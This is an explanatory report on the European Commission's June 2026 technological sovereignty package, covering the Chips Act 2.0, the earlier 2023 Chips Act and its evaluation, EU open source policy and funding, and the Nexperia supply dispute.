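# The European Commission's June 2026 measures on semiconductors and open source, and their place in its technological sovereignty package

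## Background: chips, open source software and Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, presented four initiatives that it calls a technological sovereignty package. Two are proposed EU laws: the Chips Act 2.0, on semiconductors, and the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), on data centres and cloud services. Neither will be binding until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a text. The third, an open source strategy, is a set of commitments without legal force in a section of the European Commission's policy paper *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026). The fourth, a roadmap for digital technology and AI in energy, is also a policy document, but it comes with a Delegated Regulation on rating data centres, which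 is binding once it takes effect.

A law of this kind starts with a Commission proposal. Parliament and the Council each work out their amendments, negotiate over the differences, and must both approve the same text. Approval in the Council normally takes 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Both proposals are for regulations, so they would apply directly in every member state without national legislation. The 2023 Chips Act stays in force until the Chips Act 2.0, which would repeal it, passes. The Commission chose a different form, a Communication, for the open source strategy. It adopts a Communication itself and sends it to the other institutions, with no vote to make it law. A Communication can announce spending or later proposals, and it commits the Commission politically, but national ministries have no legal duty to follow it. Only the two legislative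 proposals therefore went to Parliament and the Council for negotiation, as EUbusiness' *EU pushes for leadership in artificial intelligence cloud computing* (2026) noted at the time.

### What the Commission means by technological sovereignty

In the Communication, the European Commission defines technological sovereignty as Europe's ability "to develop, control and scale the critical technologies, infrastructure, services and data" on which its economy, security and society depend, while diversifying its suppliers and resisting foreign interference. The Commission therefore wants Europe to build more of its own industrial capacity, moving towards "a full European technology stack" (everything from chips to applications). It also wants Europe to buy from a wider range of countries, keep control of critical data, and lead in setting technical standards. The package excludes space and defence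 technology, which has its own supply rules.

The Commission argues that the measures are needed because the EU depends on foreign technology. It writes that more than 80% of the digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property the EU uses come from providers elsewhere, citing the 2024 report on EU competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister. European cloud providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there.

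The Commission insists that sovereignty "does not mean isolation, protectionism, or tech decoupling". In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*, Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president responsible, likewise described the aim as freedom from "single dominant suppliers, especially from non-like-minded countries". This is easy to accept for the diversification half of the definition, because a buyer who adds a Japanese supplier to an American one has not closed any market. It is harder to reconcile with the other half, because the Commission also wants to boost the use of chips that Europeans design and make, and to promote "EU added value" when public bodies buy cloud and AI services. Such a preference puts foreign sellers at a disadvantage even if the market otherwise remains open, and the size of that disadvantage depends on whether the preference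 is optional or mandatory for buyers.

### How a chip gets made

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit. The most complex chips have tens of billions of switches called transistors. Hardly any company makes chips entirely on its own. Several industries share the work, and a region can lead in one while having almost no presence in another.

Chip production starts with design, when engineers describe in a specialised programming language what the circuit should do. They usually license some ready-made blocks, known as "IP" (for intellectual property), such as the processor cores of the British company Arm. Many companies design chips but leave the manufacturing to others. The most prominent of these "fabless" companies is Nvidia, the American designer of the best-known AI accelerators (chips for training and running AI models).

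Designers need electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn that description into a physical layout. The software places and connects the transistors, then simulates the result before production. Three companies hold most of this market: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but has its head office in the United States.

The most demanding machines in a chip factory, or fab, are for lithography, which uses light to project the circuit pattern onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. This is Europe's strongest position in the chip supply chain, but it does not make Europe independent, since ASML's most important customers are in Asia and the United States.

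Fabrication takes hundreds of steps over weeks or months, in which the fab adds layers of material to the wafer, prints a pattern on them and etches parts away. Some companies, such as Infineon in Germany and Intel in the United States, design chips and make them in their own fabs. Foundries make chips that other companies have designed, and TSMC of Taiwan is by far the largest foundry.

Packaging is the last step. A plant cuts the wafer into single chips, tests them, connects them to the outside world and seals them. For a long time this was a cheap part of chipmaking. AI has changed that, because AI accelerators need very fast access to memory. Manufacturers provide it by placing several small chips (chiplets) and stacks of memory side by side or on top of one another so that they work as one, which the industry calls advanced packaging. A fab that makes the newest processors still has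 to send its wafers abroad for finishing if it has no advanced packaging plant nearby.

### Nodes, and where Europe stands

The industry names each generation of manufacturing technology, or node, by a number of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The number once matched a real length on the transistor but is now closer to a model name. A smaller number still means more transistors on the same area, and so more computation for the same electricity. Each step down also makes the fab more expensive, which is why so few companies still make the most advanced chips.

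Some chips don't benefit from a smaller node. A switch that controls the current in an electric car's motor has to withstand high voltage, and shrinking it would make it less able to do so. Sensors and the small controllers that run a car's windows or brakes also work well on nodes that are ten or twenty years old. Such chips are usually called "mature" or "mainstream", while "leading-edge" refers to the newest nodes, which AI accelerators and phone processors depend on.

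Europe's chip industry is mostly in mature chips. The European Commission's proposal, *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), lists Europe's strengths as power electronics, microcontrollers, photonics (chips that work with light), sensors, manufacturing equipment and materials. For chips below 5 nanometres, including AI chips, the Commission calls the EU "almost entirely dependent on the United States and Asia". Its *Questions and answers on the Technological Sovereignty Package* goes further, saying the EU has no ability to "design, produce, or package advanced chips". That is a slight overstatement, because Intel began mass production on its Intel 4 node in Ireland in 2023. However, Intel is an American company, and it controls the plant and uses it to make its own chips.

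Europe is exposed on mature chips as well as leading-edge ones. In the Communication, the Commission calls the EU excessively dependent for "both mature and advanced nodes", and its main example is Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. After the Dutch government intervened in the company, supplies faltered and the disruption reached car production. Nexperia's parts are simple and cheap, but lacking one disrupts a carmaker about as much as lacking a processor.

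### What the 10% figure measures

Almost every account of the package cites the EU's share of the world's semiconductor production. The European Commission puts it at "less than 10%" in the proposal and "only around 10%" in the Communication of the same day. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, gives the lower figure as a share of "global semiconductor production" and compares it with the 2023 Chips Act's aim of 20% by 2030.

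The figure measures revenue rather than production. According to a footnote in the proposal, it comes from IDC, a market research company, and counts the revenues of companies headquartered in the EU across the whole value chain: IP, design software, equipment, materials, fabless designers, companies with their own fabs, foundries and packaging firms.

This measure of the EU's share ignores where chips are made. It leaves out Intel's fab in Ireland and the Dresden fab of GlobalFoundries, another American company, but counts wafers that Infineon processes in Malaysia. If a government subsidised a foreign company's new fab in the EU, European output would rise but the measured share would not, at least not directly. Nexperia, which has a Dutch head office and a Chinese owner, would presumably count as European, so the measure is a poor guide to who controls a company.

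Second, the figure covers both chips and the machines for making them, including ASML's sales. Europe is far stronger in equipment than in chips, so its share for chips alone is almost certainly lower. Multiplying the 10% by the size of the world chip market would not show what European chipmakers earn, because the usual market statistics exclude equipment and design software.

The figure is a usable rough measure of European companies' role in the industry. It is a poor guide to how many chips Europe could count on in a crisis, which depends on where the fabs are, what they make and who controls them. Because it is an average, it also hides the difference that matters most to the argument for the package, between a high share for some power chips and a share near zero for AI accelerators.

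### A market that has outgrown the forecasts

Any share of revenue also depends on what the rest of the world is selling, and in 2026 that changed at a remarkable speed. The Commission put world chip revenue in 2025 at USD 700.9 billion, but the source it cites is a forecast from the spring of that year. The actual total was USD 795.6 billion, according to WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026), the work of an organisation that pools the sales data of chip companies. The same release, dated one day before the package, contained this forecast:

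| Type of chip | 2025, USD billion | 2026 forecast, USD billion | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 230.0 | 803.9 | 249.5% |
| Logic (includes AI accelerators) | 299.5 | 411.4 | 37.3% |
| Microprocessors and microcontrollers | 84.9 | 101.7 | 19.8% |
| Analog (voltage, sound, radio signals) | 86.5 | 95.4 | 10.2% |
| Optoelectronics | 43.0 | 44.2 | 2.7% |
| Discretes (single parts, such as power switches) | 30.7 | 33.2 | 8.0% |
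| Sensors | 20.9 | 21.5 | 3.0% |
| **World** | **795.6** | **1,511.2** | **89.9%** |

Even this forecast proved too low. Global chip sales reached USD 517.7 billion in the third quarter alone, according to industry data reported in Chen's *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (2026). On 1 December, WSTS raised its forecast to about USD 1.8 trillion for 2026 and about USD 2.6 trillion for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026). In June, the Commission had expected sales of USD 1.6 trillion in 2030.

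Most of the growth is in memory, which Europe hardly makes, and much of it comes from higher prices. The four slowest-growing categories in the table are analog chips, optoelectronics, discretes and sensors, roughly the goods that European chipmakers are known for. Their combined sales grow by about 7% in the spring forecast, but their share of the world market falls from 23% to 13%. A group of companies that sold only such chips and held a tenth of the world market in 2025 would end 2026 below 6%, even if it kept its share of sales in those categories. The Commission's own figure should fall less, since equipment makers profit from the boom. Still, Europe could miss a target set as a share of world revenue for reasons unrelated to European policy. *Chips Act 2 From Crisis to Strategic Vision*, a paper from Orgalim, an association of European technology industries, describes a milder case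 in which the industry's revenues rose but its market share did not.

Sales *in* Europe, which are easy to confuse with the 10%, measure where customers buy chips, regardless of who made them. According to WSTS, Europe bought about 7% of the world's chips by value in 2025. Evertiq's *Europa tappar mark trots fördubblad halvledarförsäljning* (2026) reports that Europe's purchases more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, but its share of the world market fell because the rest of the world grew faster.

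AI's share of this market depends on how "AI" is defined. Virkkunen said that AI-related components would make up more than 70% of the market by 2030. Gartner (2026), a market research company, expects AI data centres' share of chip revenue to grow from 36.5% in 2026 to more than 53% in 2030. The two figures may be compatible, because "AI-related" could include phones, cars and laptops with AI functions, but Virkkunen's figure should not be read as a forecast for data centre chips.

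### Open source software

Software can be copied, unlike a fab, and the open source strategy builds on this. A program's source code is the text that its programmers write. Most commercial vendors keep it private and supply only a version that a computer can run. Open source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it, so buyers need not treat it as a "black box", in the European Commission's phrase. Much of the world's digital infrastructure is already open source, including operating systems, cloud technology and the frameworks developers use to build AI.

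When a ministry manages its case files with a closed program, only the vendor can fix faults or add functions. If the vendor doubles the price, drops the product or has to obey a foreign government's sanctions, the ministry can pay, wait or move years of files to another program. Economists call this lock-in, and the vendor has power because switching is difficult and expensive. With open source code, the ministry can have its own experts look for security holes, hire another company to fix them, and run the same program on another provider's servers. Even if it never does any of this, having the option weakens the vendor's bargaining position.

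The protection also holds if the owner later restricts the licence. In 2023 the American company HashiCorp put new versions of Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud systems, under a more restrictive licence. Other companies continued developing the last open version under the name OpenTofu. Developers call such a split a fork. Users who disliked the new terms could switch to OpenTofu, an option that customers of a closed product would not have had.

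Open source can give a government only limited sovereignty. The right to change code is of little use without people who understand it, and public code is safer only if somebody reads it. American companies employ many of the main contributors to large open source projects. Users who run an open program on a foreign company's cloud still depend on that company for the machines. The European Commission says only that open source "can contribute" to cybersecurity, because outsiders can inspect the code and coordinate repairs. Virkkunen counted three million open source contributors and 500 for-profit open source companies in Europe, against yearly spending of around €264 billion on closed digital products and services from outside the EU.

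## 2018 to 2025: what the EU had already tried on chips and open source

In 2018 the Commission launched the Next Generation Internet initiative, which pays small grants to open source developers, and approved a scheme under which several member states jointly subsidised microelectronics. The EU later adopted a chip law with its own institutions, while its open source policy remained mostly grants and internal rules.

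### Chip policy before the 2023 Chips Act

The Commission had already failed in a first attempt to revive European chipmaking. Its 2013 strategy aimed to reverse the decline in Europe's share of world production, which would have meant doubling the value of European production between 2020 and 2025. The European Court of Auditors found in *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) that European capacity grew by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but capacity elsewhere grew faster, so Europe's share fell. Europe's share of the industry's capital spending had also fallen, from around 10% in 2000 to 4% in 2010, and had not recovered by the end of the 2010s.

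Competition law was part of the reason. EU governments generally need the Commission's approval to subsidise a company, and the Commission approved subsidies for ordinary factories only in economically weaker "assisted" regions. The 2018 scheme partly avoided this restriction because it was an Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI), a legal category that lets several member states fund risky projects up to their first industrial use. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), whose last part evaluates the 2023 Chips Act, credits the scheme with enabling at least two new fabs: Infineon's in Villach, Austria (EUR 1.6 billion), and Bosch's in Dresden (EUR 1 billion).

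The pandemic and a worldwide chip shortage followed. By 2021, German car output had fallen 34% from 2019, to a level last seen in 1975. The Commission proposed the 2023 Chips Act in February 2022, and it entered into force in September 2023. The Commission would normally carry out an impact assessment and a public consultation first for a law of this size, but it did neither. In its reply to the auditors, the European Commission (2025) cited the urgency of the shortage. The auditors pointed out that many actions in the 2013 strategy had run only to 2020, so a successor was overdue anyway. They were more worried that the Commission had never fully analysed why the 2013 strategy fell short, which left the new law open to the same problems.

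### Three pillars, with three different payers

The 2023 Chips Act has three pillars. The EU budget and the member states share the cost of the research pillar, member states pay for the factory subsidies, and the crisis pillar has almost no budget.

The research pillar, officially the Chips for Europe Initiative, had up to EUR 3.3 billion from two EU programmes to close the gap "from the lab to the fab". A research institute may get a new kind of transistor to work on a handful of wafers, but a manufacturer has to know whether the process will work on thousands with few defects. Testing this in a commercial fab takes up machines that could be making chips for sale, and hardly any start-up can afford its own. A pilot line is a shared facility where companies and researchers can test designs, equipment and processes at close to industrial scale.

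For factories, the law offers legal certainty instead of EU money. The Commission assesses subsidies case by case, in any region, if the plant is the first of its kind in the EU. The subsidy must not exceed the funding gap, roughly the amount needed to make the investment profitable. A plant can also apply for the status of "integrated production facility" or "open EU foundry"; an open foundry must reserve part of its capacity for outside customers. Both kinds of plant get help with permits and priority access to the pilot lines. In return, they must accept priority-rated orders in a crisis.

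The crisis pillar created the European Semiconductor Board, in which the member states and the Commission monitor supply chains. If a shortage threatens critical sectors such as energy, health or defence, the Commission can propose that the Council declare a crisis. Once the Council does so, the Commission can demand information from companies, require the recognised plants to fill certain orders first, and buy chips on behalf of member states that ask it to.

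### The 20% target

The law's best-known aim came from an earlier policy paper, the Commission's *2030 Digital Compass* of 2021. As the Council of the European Union later recalled, the EU was to reach "at least 20% of world production in value" of "cutting-edge and sustainable semiconductors" by 2030. The Commission expected the world market to double by then, so doubling Europe's share meant quadrupling its output.

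The auditors found that this target and its baseline measured different things. The *Digital Compass* defined cutting-edge chips as those below 5 nanometres. In 2020 only two companies, in Taiwan and South Korea, could make chips even at 5 nanometres, and the EU had no production below 22 nanometres. Europe's share of cutting-edge production was therefore zero, but the Commission used the revenue-based 10% as its baseline.

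The target also had little connection to what European industry was buying. The European Court of Auditors noted that cutting-edge chips were not the main problem in the pandemic shortage. In a 2022 survey, 43 European companies expected most of their demand over the next two years to be for chips of 65 to 90 nanometres. Chipmakers and national officials told the auditors they saw the 20% target as an aspiration. The law listed nine indicators for the research pillar but set no target values for them. It also had no measurable goals for factories and no clear timetable for the crisis tools.

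### Pilot lines, design and start-ups

The research pillar made the fastest progress. By late 2025 the Commission had committed more than 85% of its budget, and EU and national authorities had put together EUR 3.7 billion for five pilot lines:

| Pilot line | Technology | Coordinator | EU and national funding, EUR million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoIC | Processors beyond the 2-nanometre node | imec, Belgium | 1,400 |
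| FAMES | Low-power chips on wafers with an insulating layer (FD-SOI) | CEA-Leti, France | 829 |
| APECS | Advanced packaging and chiplets | Fraunhofer, Germany | 733 |
| PIXEurope | Photonic chips | ICFO, Spain | 380 |
| WBG | Power chips in materials other than silicon | CNR, Italy | 351 |

All five pilot lines were at least partly running by May 2026, and the Commission expected them to reach full capacity by the end of the year. Makers of equipment and materials were already using them to test products. Such testing may remain the main use of NanoIC, the most expensive line, for some time, because the most advanced factory approved under the Chips Act will make 12-nanometre chips and no European plant is set to adopt a process beyond 2 nanometres.

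Chip design made slower progress. European companies earn only about 1% of the world's fabless revenue, partly because design software and licensed blocks cost more than a small company can afford. The Commission responded with a shared online design platform offering tools, IP and engineering support, with about EUR 220 million in EU funding for start-ups and small companies that use it. Setting it up took seven linked calls for proposals, and the first users were to join only in the second half of 2026. Every member state and Norway also opened a competence centre to advise small companies. Most centres started in 2025 and had not yet run any training when the Commission evaluated them. Six smaller pilot lines for quantum chips were also just starting.

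Two of the law's new instruments went unused. Nobody applied to set up a European Chips Infrastructure Consortium, a new legal form meant for running pilot lines. The Commission never introduced a planned label for "design centres of excellence", because the label would have brought no money or legal advantage.

The Chips Fund, for start-ups, had the opposite problem. Of its EUR 425 million from the EU budget, EUR 300 million went through the European Innovation Council, which funds high-risk start-ups. The Innovation Council allocated all of this to 24 companies in under two years, as EUR 62 million in grants and EUR 238 million in recommended equity investment. The other EUR 125 million was a guarantee for venture capital funds, which had put EUR 116 million into 31 companies.

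The Commission calls the fund "highly effective" and concludes that it was too small. The speed of the spending supports only the conclusion about size, because start-ups will apply for public money on good terms. The test of effectiveness is whether private investors followed. In its appraisal of the evaluation, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the fund had improved access to finance, but saw only limited evidence that it had addressed the wider shortage of private capital.

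### Dresden and Magdeburg

By November 2025 the Commission had approved subsidies for eleven first-of-a-kind facilities. For eight of them the size of the investment is public:

| Company | Location | Investment, EUR billion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMC | Dresden, Germany | over 10 | Processors and controllers, 12 to 28 nm |
| STMicroelectronics and GlobalFoundries | Crolles, France | 7.5 | Low-power chips (FD-SOI) |
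| STMicroelectronics | Catania, Italy | 5 | Silicon carbide power chips |
| Infineon | Dresden, Germany | 3.54 | Power and analog chips |
| Silicon Box | Novara, Italy | 3.2 | Advanced packaging |
| onsemi | Rožnov, Czechia | 1.64 | Silicon carbide power chips |
| STMicroelectronics | Catania, Italy | 0.73 | Silicon carbide wafers |
| ams OSRAM | Premstätten, Austria | 0.57 | Mature chips (CMOS) |

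The remaining three are GlobalFoundries in Dresden, X-Fab in Erfurt and Ephos, a maker of photonic chips in Milan. An approval only allows a government to pay the subsidy. The company can still delay or cancel the plant.

Dresden benefited most from the law, with ESMC and Infineon together accounting for over 40% of the disclosed investment. ESMC is a joint venture led by TSMC, with Bosch, Infineon and NXP of the Netherlands as partners. It is due to start production in late 2027 and reach full capacity in 2029, and the European Commission described it as on schedule. Its nodes are far from the newest, but they are the ones European carmakers and machine builders use, and its three European chip company partners need the output. ESMC has also promised to prioritise German and other EU orders in a supply crisis. Subsidies were essential to the decision to build, according to the Commission,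 but the choice of Dresden depended on the suppliers, universities and skilled workers already in Saxony.

Intel's project in Magdeburg, some 200 kilometres away, had no such customers or cluster. Intel announced it in March 2022, a month after the Commission proposed the law, and planned to make chips at 1.5 nanometres. The German government offered EUR 10 billion. Intel put the project on hold in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, along with a packaging plant in Wrocław, Poland, that would mainly have finished Magdeburg's wafers.

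The Commission gives several reasons for this. Intel was losing money and market share, and its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wanted to build capacity only where demand was clear. Magdeburg was to be purely a foundry, but no customers had committed to buying its chips. Building in Europe is also expensive. IDC, the market research company behind the 10% figure, estimates that what costs EUR 1 in Taiwan costs EUR 1.45 in the EU. The subsidy could cover much of that difference but could not bring in customers. Magdeburg is therefore the most useful case for judging later plans for a leading-edge fab in Europe.

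Few plants have taken on the duties that come with official status. The Commission granted the status to four in October 2025 (ESMC, Infineon in Dresden, STMicroelectronics in Catania and ams OSRAM), and the European Parliamentary Research Service counted five by March 2026. One manufacturer applied in May 2024 without any subsidy. It wanted the status as a signal to investors and was willing to accept crisis duties, but Commission officials rejected the application because it did not qualify as first-of-a-kind.

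### What the investment totals count

In its evaluation, the Commission writes that the 2023 Chips Act has "catalysed" more than EUR 80 billion, one of several totals it uses for the law's results. The sum includes about EUR 32 billion for the eleven approved facilities, over EUR 20 billion for a second IPCEI on microelectronics and communication technologies, and around EUR 25 billion for projects that companies had announced or were still preparing. Research spending presumably makes up the rest. Almost a third of the total was therefore still at the planning stage, which is a serious reservation about the figure after Magdeburg.

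The European Commission's proposal for the Chips Act 2.0 gives a more cautious figure of over EUR 52 billion, which it describes as committed to "ongoing production facilities" under the factory pillar. The approved facilities and the IPCEI add up to the same amount. If the Commission added these together to get its figure, it overstates what was committed under the factory pillar, because the IPCEI pays for research and first industrial use under separate rules, and the Commission approved it in June 2023, before the original Chips Act took effect. Only the EUR 32 billion for the approved facilities clearly belongs to the factory pillar.

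The Commission also writes that investment has risen fivefold, to an average of EUR 8.5 billion a year. The comparison favours the law because the two figures measure different things. The earlier figure covers only what companies themselves invested between 2013 and 2021, a total of about EUR 15 billion. The new one also includes public money, and it counts approved plans under which companies will spend some of the money only towards the end of the decade. Investment has very probably risen a lot, but nobody can yet say by how much.

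The Commission controls very little of this money. The original plan was for EUR 43 billion in "policy-driven" investment by 2030, and about as much again from private companies. The European Court of Auditors calculated that the EU directly manages around EUR 4.5 billion of the combined EUR 86 billion, or 5%. The Commission approves national subsidies but has no mandate to coordinate them, so it cannot decide which technologies Europe should have or where. It also lacked full information. The auditors found that, for planned factories, it relied on sources such as press releases, ongoing negotiations and notifications from governments.

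### Forecasts for 2030

The auditors' main conclusion, published on 28 April 2025, was that the law was very unlikely to be enough to reach 20%. Euronews (2025) quoted their view that the investments were "unlikely to significantly enhance" the EU's position. They based this partly on the Commission's own July 2024 forecast that the EU's share of the global value chain would rise from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030. They also warned that a few very large projects dominate the sector, so a single cancellation can change the overall result. Intel cancelled Magdeburg three months later. The auditors asked the Commission to do an urgent "reality check" in 2025 and to start preparing a new strategy, with realistic and time-bound objectives, by 2026.

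The forecasts in the Commission's evaluation are gloomier. IDC expects EU manufacturing capacity to grow by more than 38% by 2030 once the approved projects are running. World capacity should grow about as fast, which would leave Europe's share of capacity at around 8%. Since most of the new European capacity is for mature chips, which sell at lower prices and margins, the Commission accepts that Europe's share of revenue may even decline.

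The best argument for the 2023 Chips Act is that Europe's share might have fallen steeply without it. IDC estimated that the share would have dropped from 8.5% to 5.9% because other regions were investing so heavily. Preventing that fall would be a respectable result, though far short of a doubling. The estimate deserves some caution because IDC produced it for the Commission, and because it depends on how many of the new plants companies would have built anyway, which nobody can observe.

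### The Commission's own evaluation

The law required the Commission to evaluate it by September 2026. The evaluation covers events up to November 2025 and draws on 103 replies to a public consultation, 64 survey responses, 17 interviews and 17 workshops. The Commission proposed the law and runs much of it, and the evaluation's tone is often generous. For instance, it reports that 62% of respondents thought the factory pillar met its objectives "partially or fully", though only 5% chose "fully". The evaluation's criticisms are therefore more informative than its praise, and they concern four weaknesses.

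The gap between laboratory and factory remains. The pilot lines are too new for anyone to measure their effect on production, so the Commission relies on opinions. 59% of respondents thought the lines helped at least partly, and 14% thought they did so fully. Research organisations, which run the lines, were the most positive, with 13 out of 17. Yet 8 of the 17 that answered a separate survey reported significant barriers to getting their results into industrial use. The law funded the pilot lines and made it easier to subsidise factories, but it contained no mechanism for moving a technology from one to the other. The Commission first tried to remedy this in November 2025, with a EUR 50 million call to bring packaging technologies from the pilot lines into industry.

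Private capital is scarce, especially for companies past the start-up stage. A chip company needs large sums for many years before it sells much. The European Commission blames Europe's divided capital markets, cautious investors and the rules for pension funds, and writes that growing companies tend to move abroad or sell to foreign buyers. A chip law can do little about these causes. It can only replace some of the missing private money with public money, as the Chips Fund did until its largest part ran out.

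The Commission's third criticism is that the law supported supply and neglected demand. Companies such as TSMC build leading-edge fabs where they have enough customers nearby, which is partly why TSMC agreed to build in the United States and Japan. Europe has few buyers of the newest chips, so a subsidised fab might stand half empty. Weak demand is a harder problem than a lack of subsidies, since carmakers and machine builders will not buy 2-nanometre processors just because they are made in Europe. Several participants in the Commission's workshops argued that keeping a minimum of capacity and skills in Europe mattered more than a 20% share.

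Finally, the authorities know too little about supply chains. The Commission's monitoring system mainly uses customs data, which record what crosses a border but not which company depends on which supplier. Several governments had not submitted complete lists of their key companies, and businesses were reluctant to share information that might reach competitors. The Commission kept most of its findings from industry, partly because it feared panic buying. Companies made little use of its alert system and relied on their own commercial contacts. When the Nexperia dispute broke out in autumn 2025, officials had to set up a special task force to collect evidence.

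The crisis tools were only partly ready. The Council has never declared a chip crisis. By the time of the evaluation, the Commission had not adopted the detailed rules for priority-rated orders, and the plants that would have to accept such orders will not be running before 2028. Staffing may explain some of the delay. About 20 Commission officials worked on the law, while the American CHIPS Act office started with around 120 staff. Companies also complained about slow decisions. One industry interviewee said subsidy approval took 10 to 12 months in the EU and six in South Korea and Taiwan.

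### Open source: internal rules and small grants

Open source policy began with the Commission's own IT. In October 2020 the Commission adopted an open source strategy for 2020 to 2023 ("Think Open"). It encouraged Commission departments to use open source, share their code and contribute to outside projects, and it set up a small office to help them. A decision in December 2021 made it easier for departments to publish their own software. The Commission reports in an annex to the Communication that its code-sharing platform had over 4,500 registered users and 1,280 code repositories by the end of May 2026. The 2020 strategy was useful internally, but it did not apply to national governments and was not meant to build up an industry.

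The Next Generation Internet initiative reached further, and has paid out about EUR 190 million since 2018 to more than 1,700 projects, ranging from operating systems to electronic identity. The average of roughly EUR 110,000 per project is deliberately very small by the standards of EU research funding, because individual developers and small businesses rarely have the staff to apply for a large grant. According to a Gartner study that the Commission cites, 57% of the projects offer an alternative to products already on the market, and 76% have an active community. Neither figure measures how many ministries or companies have replaced a closed product with one of these alternatives.

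The Commission puts total open source funding under the EU's 2021–2027 budget at about EUR 800 million. The annex lists around EUR 500 million for RISC-V, through the same joint undertaking that finances the pilot lines, about EUR 250 million for open software in vehicles, and over EUR 250 million for edge computing (processing data close to where devices produce it). These three alone add up to about EUR 1 billion, so the Commission's total must leave out some of this spending or count only the open source part of it.

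Chip policy and open source policy already overlapped in RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use free of charge. An instruction set is the list of basic commands that a processor understands, and software has to match it. Companies that design processors for Arm's instruction set need a licence from Arm. Using RISC-V removes that dependency, but a European RISC-V chip still needs design software and a fab, and at the newest nodes the fab would be in Asia or the United States.

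### Stewards and the Digital Commons consortium

The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 affected open source more than any other EU law in these years. It makes manufacturers responsible for the cybersecurity of products with digital elements, including software. Open source developers feared that they would be treated as manufacturers, and face the same paperwork and fines, for code they gave away. The final text exempts open source software that nobody supplies commercially. It also sets lighter obligations for stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to open source software intended for commercial use.

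A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and, depending on its role in the project, report serious incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. It does not face the law's administrative fines. Companies that build the code into their own products have the full duties of a manufacturer. This division is sensible because it puts most of the burden on those who earn money from the software. The limits of the division were still unclear in June 2026, when the European Commission was working on guidance about who counts as a steward and what stewards must do.

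In October 2025 the Commission also approved the European Digital Infrastructure Consortium for Digital Commons, a permanent organisation through which governments can build open source software together. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands founded it, and it has its seat in Paris. A consortium of this type has legal personality, so it can hire staff, sign contracts, own assets and continue after a grant ends. The chip consortium that nobody applied for was closely modelled on the same legal form. Large research institutes already hosted the chip pilot lines, whereas publicly funded open source software often has no permanent host.

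### Who pays for maintenance

The main thing missing from these efforts was money for maintenance. A grant usually pays for a defined result, such as a first version or a new function. But as long as the software is in use, somebody has to fix faults, answer security reports and keep it working as the programs around it change. This work produces little that an applicant could present as innovation. The danger became obvious in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component maintained by a small group of volunteers and built into company and government systems around the world.

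The Next Generation Internet figures point to the same gap in maintenance funding. About three quarters of the projects continued after their first grant, but only 32% had secured renewed or additional funding. Many of those that continued without it presumably depend on volunteers or an employer's goodwill. The initiative's last projects end by 2027. The Cyber Resilience Act makes the gap more pressing because it gives open source stewards new duties but no money. The first separate instrument for maintenance appears in the open source strategy of June 2026.

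## September 2025 to May 2026: how the package was drafted

The Commission restarted its working group on a new chip law in July 2025. Politicians had been asking for such a law for months, but not all wanted the same things from it. In March, 54 members of the European Parliament had written to the Commission calling for a revision focused on AI chips, which they thought the 2023 Chips Act had not covered adequately. The Draghi report had recommended creating a dedicated EU budget for semiconductors and concentrating resources for advanced chips on a single large European leader.

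The governments' request was broader. On 29 September 2025, ministers from all 27 member states signed the Semicon Coalition's declaration, which named three aims. "Prosperity" means a competitive industry that earns money in many markets. "Indispensability" means keeping technologies that the rest of the world cannot do without, such as ASML's machines today. "Resilience" means a reliable supply of trustworthy chips for critical sectors, above all in a crisis. The European Commission writes that its proposal helps implement the declaration, and it uses the same three words in the law's objectives. But the aims compete for the same money and give no order of priority.

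### The consultations

The public consultation on chips ran from 5 September to 28 November 2025 and drew 105 responses, or 103 after the Commission removed a duplicate and a test entry. Turnout was low at first, so officials added workshops. Of the 103 respondents, 87 were organisations, about half of them large, and 21 contributions came from two organised campaigns. The percentages therefore mostly reflect what the chip industry and its research partners want. They should also be read with care, because the Commission's annexes give 60 out of 97 respondents as 75%, when the correct figure is 62%.

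Of 82 respondents, 68 expected further supply disruptions within two to three years. They mostly blamed geopolitics and new trade barriers, each named by more than 60 of 78, while only 27 named transport bottlenecks. Seventy-one of 86 wanted a wider range of trading partners, and 51 of 79 thought measures to protect the EU's chip sector would be useful in a crisis. Much like the Commission, many companies thus wanted open markets in normal times and protection in an emergency.

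The consultation on open source drew over 1,600 contributions, about fifteen times as many as the one on semiconductors. Relatively few companies make chips, whereas any of Europe's millions of open source contributors could comment, so the difference is a poor measure of how much each subject mattered to Europeans.

### The Nexperia dispute

On 30 September 2025, the day after the ministers signed the declaration, the Dutch economics minister used the Goods Availability Act to intervene at Nexperia, which belongs to the Chinese electronics group Wingtech. This gave the minister the power to block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia, its future as a Dutch and European business, or Europe's supply chain. On 1 October the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that deals with disputes inside companies, took interim measures. Wingtech lost control of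 Nexperia, and court-appointed officials now oversee it.

China responded with export controls on all of Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nexperia processed wafers in Europe and sent many of them to China for packaging, so the controls stopped those chips from returning to European customers. Before the dispute, about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from a single packaging plant in Dongguan, according to the head of its Chinese arm, quoted in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

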